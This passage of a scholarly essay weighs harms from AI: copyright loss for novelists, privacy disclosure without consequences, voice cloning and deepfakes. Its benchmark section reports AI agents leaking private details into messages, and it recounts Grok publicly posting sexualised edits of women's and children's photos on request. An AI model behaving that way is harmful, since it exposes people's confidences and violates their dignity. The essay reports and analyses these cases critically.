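Other creative workers have lost income too. Hui, Reshef and Zhou, in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), compared freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork before and after the release of ChatGPT. Freelancers in work exposed to AI, such as writing and editing, got about 2% fewer jobs a month than those in less exposed work, and earned about 5% less. The comparison group makes this design stronger than a before-and-after count, but the study covers only one platform and the first months after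 ChatGPT's release, and the technology has improved greatly since then.

None of these studies isolates the effect of copying. A freelancer can lose a job to a model that never trained on anything the freelancer wrote. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that competition without copying is not infringement. They also looked for traces of borrowing by counting phrases, such as "The question circled his mind like a vulture", that occur in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a large sample of the web. Such phrases covered 45.0% of the text in the 50 top-selling books with substantial AI text, 37.7% in the top 50 without any AI text, and 19.1% in prize-winning and shortlisted novels.

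That is a real difference between AI books and human ones, but the gap between popular and literary fiction is much larger. The measure also can't show that a book copied from any particular title, as Chakrabarty and colleagues accept.

Even if AI-written books are costing novelists money, it is hard to trace one novelist's loss to the copying of that novelist's books. Had Meta left *Sandman Slim* out of its training data, Llama would have written fantasy just as well. The same is true of almost every other book, although a model trained on no fiction at all would probably write bad novels. This is overdetermination again, with a huge number of books instead of two suppliers. Sag argues that individual rights are a poor fit for collective harms of this kind. Judges can avoid the problem in a fair use case because the fourth fair use factor requires them to consider widespread copying, but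 they could not use the same reasoning to work out what Meta owes Kadrey.

If developers could train a model to write novels equally well using only licensed and out-of-copyright books, AI-written books would still flood the market. Human authors would lose the same readers, but none of them could complain of copying. Readers may gain from more and cheaper books, so Chakrabarty and colleagues leave open whether people are worse off overall.

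### Copying that costs no sale

A court can dismiss a copyright lawsuit for failing to show a loss before it considers fair use. Raw Story and AlterNet, two American news sites, sued OpenAI for removing authors' names and copyright notices from their articles before using them for training. In November 2024 Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case because the publishers had not shown a concrete injury, which federal courts require in privacy cases as well as copyright ones. The publishers had not shown that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles without the notices, and McMahon thought it unlikely to do so because it had trained on so much other text. She observed that their real objection was to OpenAI using their work without payment.

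*Raw Story* is a narrow precedent because the publishers sued only under a statute about removing copyright notices, not for copyright infringement. Another judge in the same courthouse, Jed Rakoff, let The Intercept proceed with a similar claim against OpenAI. He reasoned that the injury was close enough to infringement, which courts have always treated as a ground for suing. The two judges disagreed mainly about whether interfering with a right is an injury in itself.

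In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. The judges did not have to settle whether this cost the songwriters anything. They held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics because the models had memorised them, and that the answers were further copies. They held OpenAI responsible, not the users who had asked, which is the reverse of Anthropic's position in California.

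German law has no general fair use defence, so GEMA did not need to prove that anyone had stopped paying for the songs. OpenAI relied instead on an exception that allows copying to analyse text. The judges replied that memorising the lyrics affects songwriters' interest in earning from their work, while analysis alone does not. The prospect of loss therefore helped to explain where the exception ends, but GEMA could win without an actual loss. On this approach, a model that memorised a novel would infringe copyright even if no user ever asked for any of the text.

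When fair use does not apply, American law also compensates owners without proof of loss. An owner who registered the work in time can claim *statutory damages*, which the court sets between $750 and $150,000 per work, depending partly on whether the infringement was wilful. That rule exposed Anthropic to very large damages for its pirated library. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a settlement approved in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). The settlement covers roughly 500,000 books, or about $3,000 each before legal fees. If a copy costs $30, that is about a hundred times what Anthropic would have paid to buy the book.

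Alsup had already held that the training was fair use, so the payment is better evidence of what piracy can cost than of what training can, although Mills describes it as a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. An author whose book Anthropic had bought and scanned could claim nothing under the settlement, even though the company had also used that book for training.

A reader who takes a chapter only out of curiosity costs the novelist nothing, and that chapter does not add to the flood of new books. If other readers take chapters instead of buying the book, the lost sales are a loss in the ordinary sense. So is any income lost to the flood, though it may be hard to trace to one developer's copying. An unpaid licence fee is a loss only if the novelist had a right to charge it.

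The developer still included the novel in its product without asking. A fee would not settle that complaint for a novelist who would have refused at any price, and the complaint does not depend on how many copies the book sells afterwards.

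## Whether exposing private facts is harmful when nothing follows from it

Gay Talese's book *The Voyeur's Motel* (2016) is about Gerald Foos, a motel owner near Denver who claimed to have secretly watched his guests' intimate lives for decades. Foos insisted that this was harmless because the guests did not know. The philosopher Boonin (2017) thinks Foos was wrong about what harm is, as is anyone who believes that what you don't know can't hurt you.

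A guest Foos watched is in much the same position as the woman whose illness a model disclosed. A stranger learned something intimate about her and did nothing with it, and she never found out. On the counterfactual account, we compare her stay with the same stay without Foos watching. If only her experiences affect her welfare, the two are equally good and Foos did not harm her. Someone who follows Feinberg can answer that she had a stake in who saw her undressed, so Foos set back her interests, much as a libel she never heard about would. And if people can be wronged without being harmed, her complaint against Foos does not depend on her being worse off, and resembles the homeowner's complaint against the napping intruder.

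Solomon (2010), a philosopher answering a reader's question about a man who spied on his roommate, accepts that an undiscovered peeping Tom may act wrongly even if he hurts nobody. She adds that the man's secret probably damages his friendship with the roommate anyway. A motel guest has no friendship with the owner to damage, so her case is a better test of whether exposure itself is harmful.

An essay in The Point recalls an interviewer asking the journalist Glenn Greenwald for evidence that American surveillance of phone calls and emails had harmed anyone specific. The essayist wanted to shout that the spying was the evidence. That is a good answer if being spied on makes a person's life worse, but if the answer means only that spying is wrong, calling it a harm adds nothing, as Duff said of attempts to broaden the word's meaning.

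Tony Doyle argues in *Privacy and perfect voyeurism* that watching someone is not even wrong if nobody discovers or publicises it, although he would punish it severely when it comes to light and does harm. He rejects several opposing arguments, including Stanley Benn's claim in 1971 that a hidden watcher deceives people, who then decide how to behave in the false belief that they are alone. Draeger (2011), in *What Peeping Tom Did Wrong*, also lists deceit as a fault, separately from any harmful consequences.

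Benn's argument seems right about the guest, and it partly applies to the woman. She still chooses what to tell people in the belief that only her doctor and family know, and the model has made that belief false.

Foos also took a risk, as Edwards said the careful intruder does. While watching, Foos could not have known that it would have no consequences, and once Talese's book appeared, former guests could learn what he had done. A model that discloses a diagnosis creates the same kind of risk.

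### Counting the damage

The best-known classification of privacy harms, in *Privacy Harms* (2022) by the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, has seven kinds: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, relationship, discrimination and autonomy harms. A stalker who finds an address may cause physical harm, and a fraudster with a bank number may cause economic harm. Most of these harms happen after the information gets out, and none of those happened to the woman.

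Citron and Solove's autonomy harms, by contrast, include people's loss of control over their data and the defeat of their expectations about it, which could cover the woman whether or not she suffers for it. Their list therefore includes both the damage that follows from a disclosure and the loss of control itself. They also argue that courts should not always require proof of harm, particularly when a lawsuit is meant to deter companies from misusing data.

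Calo, in *Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, defines privacy harm more narrowly. A *subjective* harm is the unwanted perception that someone is observing you. An *objective* harm is the use of information against you, as in identity theft or a leak that reveals an undercover agent. Calo compares the two to assault, the anticipation of a blow, and battery, the blow itself. The woman suffers neither harm, because she perceives nothing and the stranger does nothing with the information. Calo can still say that someone violated her privacy, because on his account a violation can occur without a harm. A harm can also occur without a violation, as when a man wrongly believes that his neighbour is filming him.

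Definitions like Calo's have the advantage that investigators can look for fear or fraud. Cofone argues in *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy* that such definitions get the value of privacy wrong. He uses the term "privacy fallacy" for believing both that privacy is an important social value and that losing it matters only when something tangible follows, such as theft. In his view, privacy also supports dignity and autonomy. The two beliefs are logically consistent, since seat belts are important even though they matter only because of crashes. But anyone who holds both has to accept that the only objectionable thing about the model's answer was the risk it created.

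### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different test in 2004. According to her theory of *contextual integrity*, a breach of privacy is a flow of information that violates the norms of the setting in which people shared it. She describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, which she calls the *transmission principle*.

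Here are three flows of the same diagnosis.

| | She tells her sister | Her doctor writes to a specialist | The model answers the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The woman | The doctor | The model |
| Recipient | Her sister | The specialist | The stranger |
| Subject | The woman | The woman | The woman |
| Type of information | Diagnosis | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Terms | In confidence | For treatment, under a professional duty | To anyone who asks, for any purpose |
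| Fits the norms? | Yes | Yes | No |

The subject and the type of information stay the same, so a rule that marked diagnoses as secret would either forbid the doctor's letter or fail to explain what is wrong with the model's answer. Changing one entry can change whether a disclosure is appropriate. If the recipient were a paramedic who had found her unconscious, the model's answer would probably be appropriate. If she had described the illness in a published memoir, she would have shared it on different terms, and the stranger could reasonably ask what she wrote. If she were a head of government seeking re-election, people would disagree about whether the model's answer was appropriate.

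None of the theory's five entries covers what happened afterwards. Foos breached the norms of a motel room on the first night he watched, whatever became of his notes. The theory therefore fits well with the view that people can be wronged without being harmed, but a norm is not quite the same as a claim that one person has against another. In a village where husbands customarily read their wives' letters, a husband who does so breaches no local norm, but his wife still has a good complaint.

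Nissenbaum anticipated this objection. She presumes that established norms are right but allows people to overturn them if another practice better serves moral values and the purposes of the setting. Medical confidentiality does well on this test because patients who trust it tell their doctors the truth. The test considers the consequences of the general practice, so it makes no difference that the stranger did nothing with this particular diagnosis.

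### The files that stayed in the database

Lawyers have to decide whether anyone can sue over a disclosure that has no consequences. In American federal courts, a person seeking damages must show concrete harm. Raw Story's claim against OpenAI failed because it did not meet this requirement. The leading case, *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), concerned false information in credit files.

TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold businesses an alert that flagged any customer whose name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The alert compared only first and last names. In February 2011, a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a Nissan because of the alert, so his wife bought it in her name. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their files. During the seven months at issue, TransUnion sent businesses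 reports on 1,853 of them and kept the other 6,332 files in its own records. A jury awarded each member of the group about $7,300, more than $60 million in all, and an appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the 1,853 could sue over the inaccurate files and the 6,332 could not. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared an unsent alert to an insulting letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer. The risk of a future disclosure was also not enough to support a claim for damages. He suggested that a woman who drives ahead of a reckless motorist and gets home safely has reason to celebrate, not to sue. He added that many of the 6,332 would first learn of their "injury" when they received a cheque compensating them for it.

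The judges' treatment of the other 1,853 people, however, suggests that harm does not require a loss. Ramirez presented evidence only about his own experience, so the judges did not know whether any of the others had lost a sale or a loan. The judges still had "no trouble" finding concrete harm, because TransUnion had sent the reports. They relied on an analogy with defamation, where courts generally presume that publishing the statement causes harm. The opinion also lists the disclosure of private information and intrusion on someone's seclusion among the harms that American courts have traditionally recognised.

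So a guest who discovered what Foos had done would have a strong case without having to show any further consequences. The woman's case is weaker because the traditional American claim for disclosing private facts requires publicity, which usually means telling the public at large. She would have to persuade a judge that telling one stranger was similar enough.

Justice Clarence Thomas and the court's three liberals dissented. According to the Federalist Society's summary, Thomas argued from the historical treatment of legal injuries to private rights. This comes close to saying that people can sue over a wrong that did them no harm, although Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* reports that he also thought the 6,332 class members had been harmed.

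### Loss of control in European law

European judges use a broader idea of damage. Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to compensation for "material or non-material damage" caused by a breach of the regulation. The EU's Court of Justice has spent several years working out what counts as non-material damage.

*Judicial Uncertainties and Current Issues in the Compensation of Non Material Damages* (Arpali, 2026) treats the May 2023 ruling in *Österreichische Post* as a turning point. Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to estimate which political party people were likely to favour. One man was offended by its guess about him, which the company had not passed on. The EU's Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. It also held that national courts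 may not require the harm to reach a minimum level of seriousness, so someone who proves even a small upset can be compensated for it.

Bristows' *GDPR more CJEU decisions on compensation for non-material damage* describes two 2024 rulings on data that had reached the wrong people, or may have. In one, the Court held that victims of data theft can claim compensation even if no identity theft follows. In the other, a tax return that mentioned disabilities and religious affiliation had gone to the wrong address, and the claimants could not show how much anyone had read. The Court accepted that their fear of misuse could count as damage, but claimants cannot merely assert such fear, and national judges must check that it is well founded.

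In September 2025 the Court added annoyance to the feelings that can count as harm. A bank employee had sent details of a job applicant's salary negotiations to someone outside the recruitment process. According to heise online's *Job application data breach*, the applicant felt humiliated and worried that other employers would hear about the negotiations. The Court held that such feelings count if the claimant proves them.

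None of this helps someone who feels nothing because she doesn't know her data was exposed. For her, the important question is whether losing control of data is itself damage or only a cause of damage. The Court restated its position in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026). A man had signed up for an optician's newsletter, asked thirteen days later to see the data the company held on him, and demanded €1,000 when it refused. The Court said that non-material damage includes the "loss of control" over one's data, even if nobody misuses it. But a claimant must show damage distinct from the breach itself, and cannot recover if his own conduct was the determining cause of that damage, as when he hands over data to manufacture a claim.

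It is hard to say how someone can prove a loss of control separately from the breach that caused it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice faced this problem in November 2025, after details of a music streaming service's users were offered for sale on the darknet. *GDPR damages for loss of control in the EU* (Allnutt and Becker, 2026) explains that the court found the EU rulings inconsistent on whether loss of control may "cause" damage or "constitute" it, with wording that varies between translations. The court chose "constitute", reasoning that there would otherwise have to be some intermediate damage between losing control and suffering the consequences, and it was unclear what that could be.

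That is the legal version of the view held by the control theorists in the previous chapters, and the German argument for it is good. But the case did not depend on it, because someone had already misused the data and the claimant was worried.

Other courts have been stricter about proof. According to Freshfields, a German appeal court accepted the principle but dismissed a claim because the claimant had not shown any loss of control. In France, the bank Natixis fired an employee who had repeatedly clicked on its fake phishing emails and typed insults in place of his login details. An appeal court awarded him €5,000, holding that the bank had breached the GDPR in gathering the evidence and that this had "necessarily" harmed him. *Violation du RGPD* (Wery, 2026) reports that France's highest civil court rejected the view that the breach necessarily caused harm.

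The contrast with the United States is clearest when thieves take data and do nothing with it. After hackers stole the records of 1.2 million people from Latvia's road traffic authority, Ineta Ziemele, a judge at the Court of Justice, said on television, not in a ruling, that the victims did not need to wait for misuse, because "harm has already been caused to us" (Daily Baltic's *EU judge says CSDD data breach victims deserve compensation* (2026)). American victims in the same position would need to show more than the risk of misuse to claim damages.

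The gap is narrower for TransUnion's 6,332 unsent files. Allnutt and Becker suggest that a European claimant will arguably have to show that a third party gained access to the data. If so, the people in those files might get no compensation in Europe either, unless they found out and were upset. The woman with the illness has a stronger claim because a stranger learned her diagnosis. Under the German approach she would not need to prove distress, but she would have to find out about the exposure before she could sue.

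### Facts that nobody disclosed

These rulings mostly concern leaked records. A model can also expose a fact that no record contains. Suppose the woman never mentioned her illness online, but a charity's website shows her on a sponsored walk, she once asked a gardening forum about a medicine that makes skin burn easily, and her employer's staff page shows that she now works part-time. Few people would have seen all three pages. A model that searches the web can find them in seconds and suggest a diagnosis.

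In *Harm and Power in the Information Economy*, Cofone (2024) compares each item of data to a puzzle piece. We may know which pieces we have shared, but we don't know what someone else can infer by combining them, so consent to sharing a piece is not informed consent to those inferences. Other people hold pieces too. If the woman's brother writes about a hereditary condition, he reveals something about her odds of having it.

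It is hard to say what she has lost control of, because she chose to let people see the forum question and never had much power over the staff page. She relied on nobody taking the trouble to connect the two. A model makes connecting them easy, which removes a protection that no one had needed to write into a rule.

In September 2026, the Court of Justice considered a related problem in a case brought by 17 minority shareholders in Latvia. Partly to prevent money laundering, Latvian law put shareholders' names, identity numbers and contact addresses online, where anyone could download them anonymously and in bulk. In a press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), the Court said that EU law forbids such disclosure when people can get access without meeting any condition, such as showing a legitimate interest. In Nissenbaum's vocabulary, the Court objected to the terms of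 transmission, since the same facts could go to some recipients if they had a reason to ask.

Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) argue in *What's Privacy Good for?* that contextual integrity cannot account for inference, because the theory covers only meaningful items such as a person's age and leaves out what software can infer from other data. They also object that a theory built on norms cannot condemn a practice that has become normal, such as posting photographs online, even after someone invents a way to turn the photographs into fake pornography.

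Their alternative is to treat privacy as a shield against specific harms. They borrow Solove's example of a religious leader who wants everyone to know his role but does not want anyone to discriminate against him for it. Keeping the role secret would be the wrong protection for him.

To test the idea, they asked 400 college and university students about AI systems that infer personal traits and use them to predict who will drop out of a course or to choose whom to hire. The survey covered six types of data and 14 harms, including manipulation and stereotyping. Students expected harm from using demographic and personality data, even though they did not consider such data especially private. They thought that using traits like creativity and motivation would lead to biased or inconsistent decisions in education, but not in hiring. Women, older students and non-white students were more concerned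 overall.

The survey is good evidence that people worry about uses of data that a secrecy rule would not cover, but it measures the harms students expect, not how often those harms occur. The objection about inference also seems too strong. When a model tells a stranger that a woman probably has a certain illness, that statement has a sender, a recipient, a subject, a type of information and terms of sharing, like any other. The objection is stronger for a hiring score that depends on an inferred disability, because no one ever states that the applicant is disabled.

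The proposal faces the same difficulty as other accounts based on damage when a disclosure has no consequences. If nothing bad happens to the woman, then under the proposal the shield has worked. Gajavalli and colleagues could add a stranger's knowledge of private facts to their list of harms, but they would then need a theory like Nissenbaum's to determine which strangers and which facts count.

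### Tests of what AI agents pass on

Models most commonly expose private facts by passing on information they can already access. An *agent* is a model that carries out tasks by using other software, often with access to its user's email, calendar and documents. An agent asked to send a colleague the office shopping list may include the personal items listed alongside.

Researchers have built tests for AI models based on contextual integrity. Earlier tests mainly asked models to judge whether a described flow of information was appropriate. PrivaCI-Bench (2025) did this using privacy laws and real court cases. AgentDAM, also from 2025, had agents carry out tasks on websites and checked whether they used private information they did not need. Testing what agents do matters because models may act differently from how they judge. MPCI-Bench (2026) notes in a survey of the field that other researchers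 have studied this gap.

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents 117 everyday requests in a simulated set of personal apps, with no attacker trying to trick them. In each scenario, the agent had to write a message that included certain items and left out others. On average, the agents leaked at least one forbidden item in 67.9% of scenarios, and 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half. An agent could be good at the task and still leak often. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything required in 81.2% of scenarios and leaked in 13.7%, compared with 96.6% and 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

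An automated search selected scenarios likely to cause leaks, so Goel and Gurevych treat the scores as a ranking of agents, not an estimate of how often leaks happen in real use. They also found that, among agents that attempted the task, three simple safeguards each cut leaks by at least 33 percentage points while improving performance. This suggests that many of the leaks came from carelessness rather than a real conflict between helping the user and keeping a confidence.

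Newer models do better in some cases but still leak often. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for 12 agents on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate, and the agent sends the hiring manager a sensitive detail from the background check. An item counted as protected only if a language model judged sharing it inappropriate in all three roles it played, which had strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy. A further check compared the flow of information with the text of a privacy law or policy.

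Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, leaked least often, in 32.5% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked most often, in 94.4%. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% or 45.0%, depending on the software it ran in. Repeating each task five times exposed more leaks, with Claude Opus 5 leaking at least once in 46.0% of tasks. The tasks were unusually hard because Guo and colleagues kept only those that had already made another agent leak.

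On average, the 12 agents leaked 17.1% of the credit card details and 29.4% of the US social security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. A leaked card number can lead directly to fraud, while a leaked preference usually has no further consequence. The pattern is consistent with developers having taught models to guard information whose exposure causes a loss, but we can't tell from the scores whether that is the reason. Models may simply have found card numbers easier to recognise, because card numbers, unlike preferences, look private in any setting.

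*Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that *fine-tuning*, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can make a model worse at following contextual privacy norms, even when the examples are harmless and the training has an unrelated purpose. The evidence includes a test of 493 scenarios, each defined by Nissenbaum's five parameters.

The agents in Guo and colleagues' tasks revealed the secrets of only fictional people, so nobody lost anything from the leaks. The researchers still counted the leaks as failures because each item had reached someone who should not have received it.

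## Whether imitation harms the person or company imitated

What an imitated party can complain about depends on what the model imitates. A writer's style helps them earn a living, a voice or face identifies its owner to other people, and a sexual image concerns the body. An AI model's behaviour is the product of a company, which has no feelings. Imitation also differs from disclosure. A model that discloses a woman's diagnosis passes on a fact about her, but when a model writes new stories in an author's style, the author cannot point to a copied sentence or a broken confidence.

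### Style

Copyright covers the words of a book but not its style. Anyone may write short, plain sentences about war and fishing without owing Ernest Hemingway's heirs anything, as long as the sentences are their own.

The usual defence of the freedom to imitate a style is that writers learn by imitation. Raymond Chandler taught himself to write crime stories by making a detailed synopsis of one by Erle Stanley Gardner, the creator of Perry Mason, rewriting the story from it and comparing the result with the original. He admitted this to Gardner in a letter, adding that he had been a bit sore that he couldn't sell the result. If Gardner had owned his style as well as his text, Chandler might have needed his permission to publish his own books.

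A right over style would also last a long time if it followed American copyright, which generally runs for 70 years after the author's death. Whoever wrote the first hard-boiled detective stories could have kept everyone else out of the genre for most of a century. Styles have no clear boundaries either, so a judge would find it much harder to say where one author's dry humour stops and another's begins than to count the sentences their books share.

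These arguments date from a time when an imitator needed months to write a book. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested how well AI models imitate authors. The researchers chose 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, and paid 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate them in passages of up to 450 words. The writers worked from 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

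Readers then compared a human passage with an AI one, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that was better written or closer to the author's style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online. The writers strongly preferred the human passages on both counts. The general readers had no clear preference on style but thought the AI passages were better written.

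For 30 living authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete works. Using a method close to Chandler's, they had a model summarise each passage of the books and trained GPT-4o to write the passage from the summary. The writers reversed their verdict, favouring the AI passage about 74% of the time for style and 58% for quality. The general readers favoured it about 80% and 70% of the time. An AI detector that had flagged 97% of the earlier AI passages flagged only 3% of the new ones. None of the new passages repeated the authors' text word for word.

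Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words typically cost $81, while the human writers would have earned $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. That $81 covers only raw text, which someone would still have to shape into a novel.

The human competitors in this experiment were also imitators, so the experiment shows that a fine-tuned model can imitate Han Kang better than a promising young writer can, but not that readers would choose the model over Han Kang. Passages of 450 words are too short to test whether a plot is coherent, and nobody had to buy anything. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that readers might have chosen differently had they known which passages came from a machine. The models were already old by late 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

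The experiment gives some reason to doubt Judge Chhabria's view that AI competition threatens famous authors less than unknown ones. It also points to a loss that would be easier to trace than market dilution, because fine-tuning a model on an author's works requires copies of them. If readers bought the imitation instead of the author's next novel, the copying would probably be a but-for cause of the loss.

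Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fair use should not cover fine-tuning a model on one author's books to emulate that author, though they think general-purpose training has a stronger claim to fair use. They object to the copying of the books, not to the output's resemblance to them. They point out that a thousand people who had read Barbara Cartland could write competing romances without infringing anything.

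Some of the injury to writers is not financial. In a related experiment, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), many writers who learned they had preferred AI prose began to see the value of writing in the process and intention behind it. Their distress seems real, but it is hard to treat as a complaint by the imitated authors. A chess player may feel something similar about a program that has never studied the player's games.

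Authors have a clearer complaint when someone puts their name on the imitation. In August 2023 Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, found books on Amazon under her name that she had not written and suspected were AI-generated. People who bought them would judge her by them even if the writing sounded nothing like hers.

### Voice and face

In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose portrait a flour company had put on some 25,000 advertisements without asking her. Roberson had no career as a model to protect, and nobody thought the portrait unflattering, but she said the publicity had humiliated her and made her ill. The state legislature responded the next year by banning the use of a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent.

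American lawyers call this kind of protection the *right of publicity*. It varies from state to state, and celebrities now use it largely to protect the income they can earn from being recognised. The singer Bette Midler's case doesn't fit that use or Roberson's complaint very well. In the 1980s an advertising agency asked Midler to sing in a car commercial. When she declined, the agency hired one of her former backing singers to sound as much like her as possible. Midler won, although the imitation had taken away her power to refuse rather than any fee she was willing to accept.

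Voice actors brought a similar complaint against Lovo, a company that sold computer-generated narration. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025), Lovo employees hired Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage through the freelancing site Fiverr in 2019 and 2020 without revealing who they worked for. The law firm Fredrikson (2025) writes that the actors claimed Lovo had promised to use the recordings only for internal research. Lehrman later heard a synthetic copy of his voice narrating part of a podcast. Lovo was selling the voices to subscribers under false names.

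In July 2025 Judge Paul Oetken dismissed the actors' federal trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. American copyright in a recording covers the recorded sounds, not new sounds that imitate them. He let the actors proceed for breach of contract and under New York's publicity statute, which was enacted after Roberson's defeat. Libertarian Guide's *Begun the Clone War, Has* reprints his description of the statute as "tailored to balance the unique interests" at stake, unlike copyright and trademark law.

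The actors' complaint is partly about income, since a clone can take work from the person it copies. The size of that loss is uncertain because some of Lovo's customers bought cheap narration and would never have hired an actor. The false names make damage to reputation less likely, because most listeners would not have known whose voice they were hearing. Loss of control is the easiest harm to establish because, if the allegations are true, Lovo used the actors' voices for something other than what they had agreed to.

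The voice actors suing Lovo may never get a verdict. Lovo filed for liquidation, and Judge Oetken paused the case in May 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports. The company estimated its assets at about $245,000.

A right over one's voice is harder to defend when the resemblance is natural. In 2023, OpenAI asked the actress Scarlett Johansson to voice ChatGPT, and she declined. *Scraping for Me, Not for Thee* (Sherman, 2025) recounts that in 2024 OpenAI released a voice called Sky, which Johansson found "eerily similar" to her own. OpenAI withdrew Sky but said the voice belonged to another actress speaking naturally. If that is right, Johansson's control over how she sounds conflicts with the other actress's freedom to earn a living from her natural voice. Midler's imitator, by contrast, deliberately copied her voice.

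Newer laws extend protection beyond advertising and beyond famous people. Tennessee amended its publicity statute in 2024 to cover simulated voices. A Danish proposal on *deepfakes* (realistic AI-made images, video or audio of real people) goes further. It would forbid anyone to publish a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice without consent, and would give performers a separate right over imitations of their performances, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026).

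The Danish government had planned for the law to take effect on 1 July 2026 but did not introduce the bill until October. The bill still needed parliament's approval at that point, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). Cyprus had adopted a similar right in March, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*. Such a national law has limited reach. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that large platforms would only have to block the material within Denmark, so people elsewhere could still see it.

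The Danish bill mainly protects people's control over imitations of themselves. A person could invoke it without being famous, losing money or showing that the imitation was insulting. But according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026), the bill would allow satire, parody and political or social criticism unless it amounts to misinformation that seriously endangers others. A minister could therefore stop a fake video of herself opening a supermarket, but not an obviously satirical sketch about her.

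*Denmark Deepfake Strategy Anchored In Copyright, Not Privacy* (Thompson, 2025) reports a Danish lawyer's view that it is odd to put such a right in a copyright statute, because copyright normally protects creative works. The economic case for copyright does not apply either. An author may need the prospect of royalties to finish a novel, but a person's likeness exists without any such incentive. The right makes more sense as protection for people's social standing or their say in how others present them.

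### Sexual deepfakes

In 2018 a pornographic video with the face of the journalist Rana Ayyub spread on social media across India. Ayyub could see that the body was not hers. She later described being taken to hospital with palpitations and anxiety, and becoming more guarded in what she posted online. Her account shows that a person can suffer badly from an image she knows to be false, though she was also facing a wider campaign of harassment at the time, and we can't tell from her account how common such effects are.

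Imitation can harm a person even when it deceives no one. *A new sense of self*, a commentary by the intellectual property firm Dennemeyer, suggests that deepfakes may cause severe distress even when they are obviously false. It offers no measurements to support this judgement, but there is a good reason to believe it. A libel loses much of its force once everyone knows it is untrue, but someone who knows that a sexual image is fake can still enjoy it, share it and think of it when they next meet the woman it shows.

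In early January 2026, users of the social network X replied to women's photographs by asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to show the women in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the photographs were of children. Anyone following the conversation could read the request above the picture, so few people can have thought the pictures were real. The women complained that strangers had undressed them in front of an audience.

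Regulators acted without waiting to find out whether anyone had been fooled. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened its own two weeks later. X first restricted the feature to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

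American federal law depends more on whether people would believe the fake is real. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images without consent, and it covers AI-made images only if a reasonable person could not tell them from real ones. If the fake shows an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or that the fake caused it. That harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. To count as intimate under the Act, an image must show nudity or sexual conduct, so most of the bikini pictures would not qualify.

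The Act also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a duty that took effect in May 2026. To request removal, the person depicted has to say that she did not consent, but she does not have to prove harm. It makes sense to require less for removal than for a conviction, since deleting a picture burdens its publisher far less than a prison sentence does.

An image that nobody else sees is a harder case. Suppose a man uses an AI tool to make a sexual picture of a colleague, looks at it alone and deletes it. Neither the TAKE IT DOWN Act's offence nor the Danish right for ordinary people would apply, because he has published nothing. Under British law, however, it is an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent. Parliament created the offence in 2025, and the government brought it into force soon after the Grok episode.

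The colleague is in a similar position to the motel guests Gerald Foos watched, except that Foos learned what his guests looked like undressed, while the man has learned nothing about his colleague because the software invented the body. The philosopher Carl Öhman asked in 2020 why it should be wrong to make a private sexual picture of someone if it is permissible to fantasize about the same thing. He answered that we can't judge such pictures one at a time, because the practice as a whole helps to degrade women.

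That answer resembles a rule consequentialist's, and it invites Duff and Ripstein's objection that the colleague's complaint is about what this man did to her. She may have such a complaint anyway. A fantasy uses only his memory of her, but the tool uses her photograph, which she shared for other purposes. Unlike a thought, the picture can also leak from his phone. The risk of a leak matters more to a developer, because a model can't distinguish the pictures that will stay private from those that won't, and a user who is refused a picture loses very little.

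### Another model's behaviour

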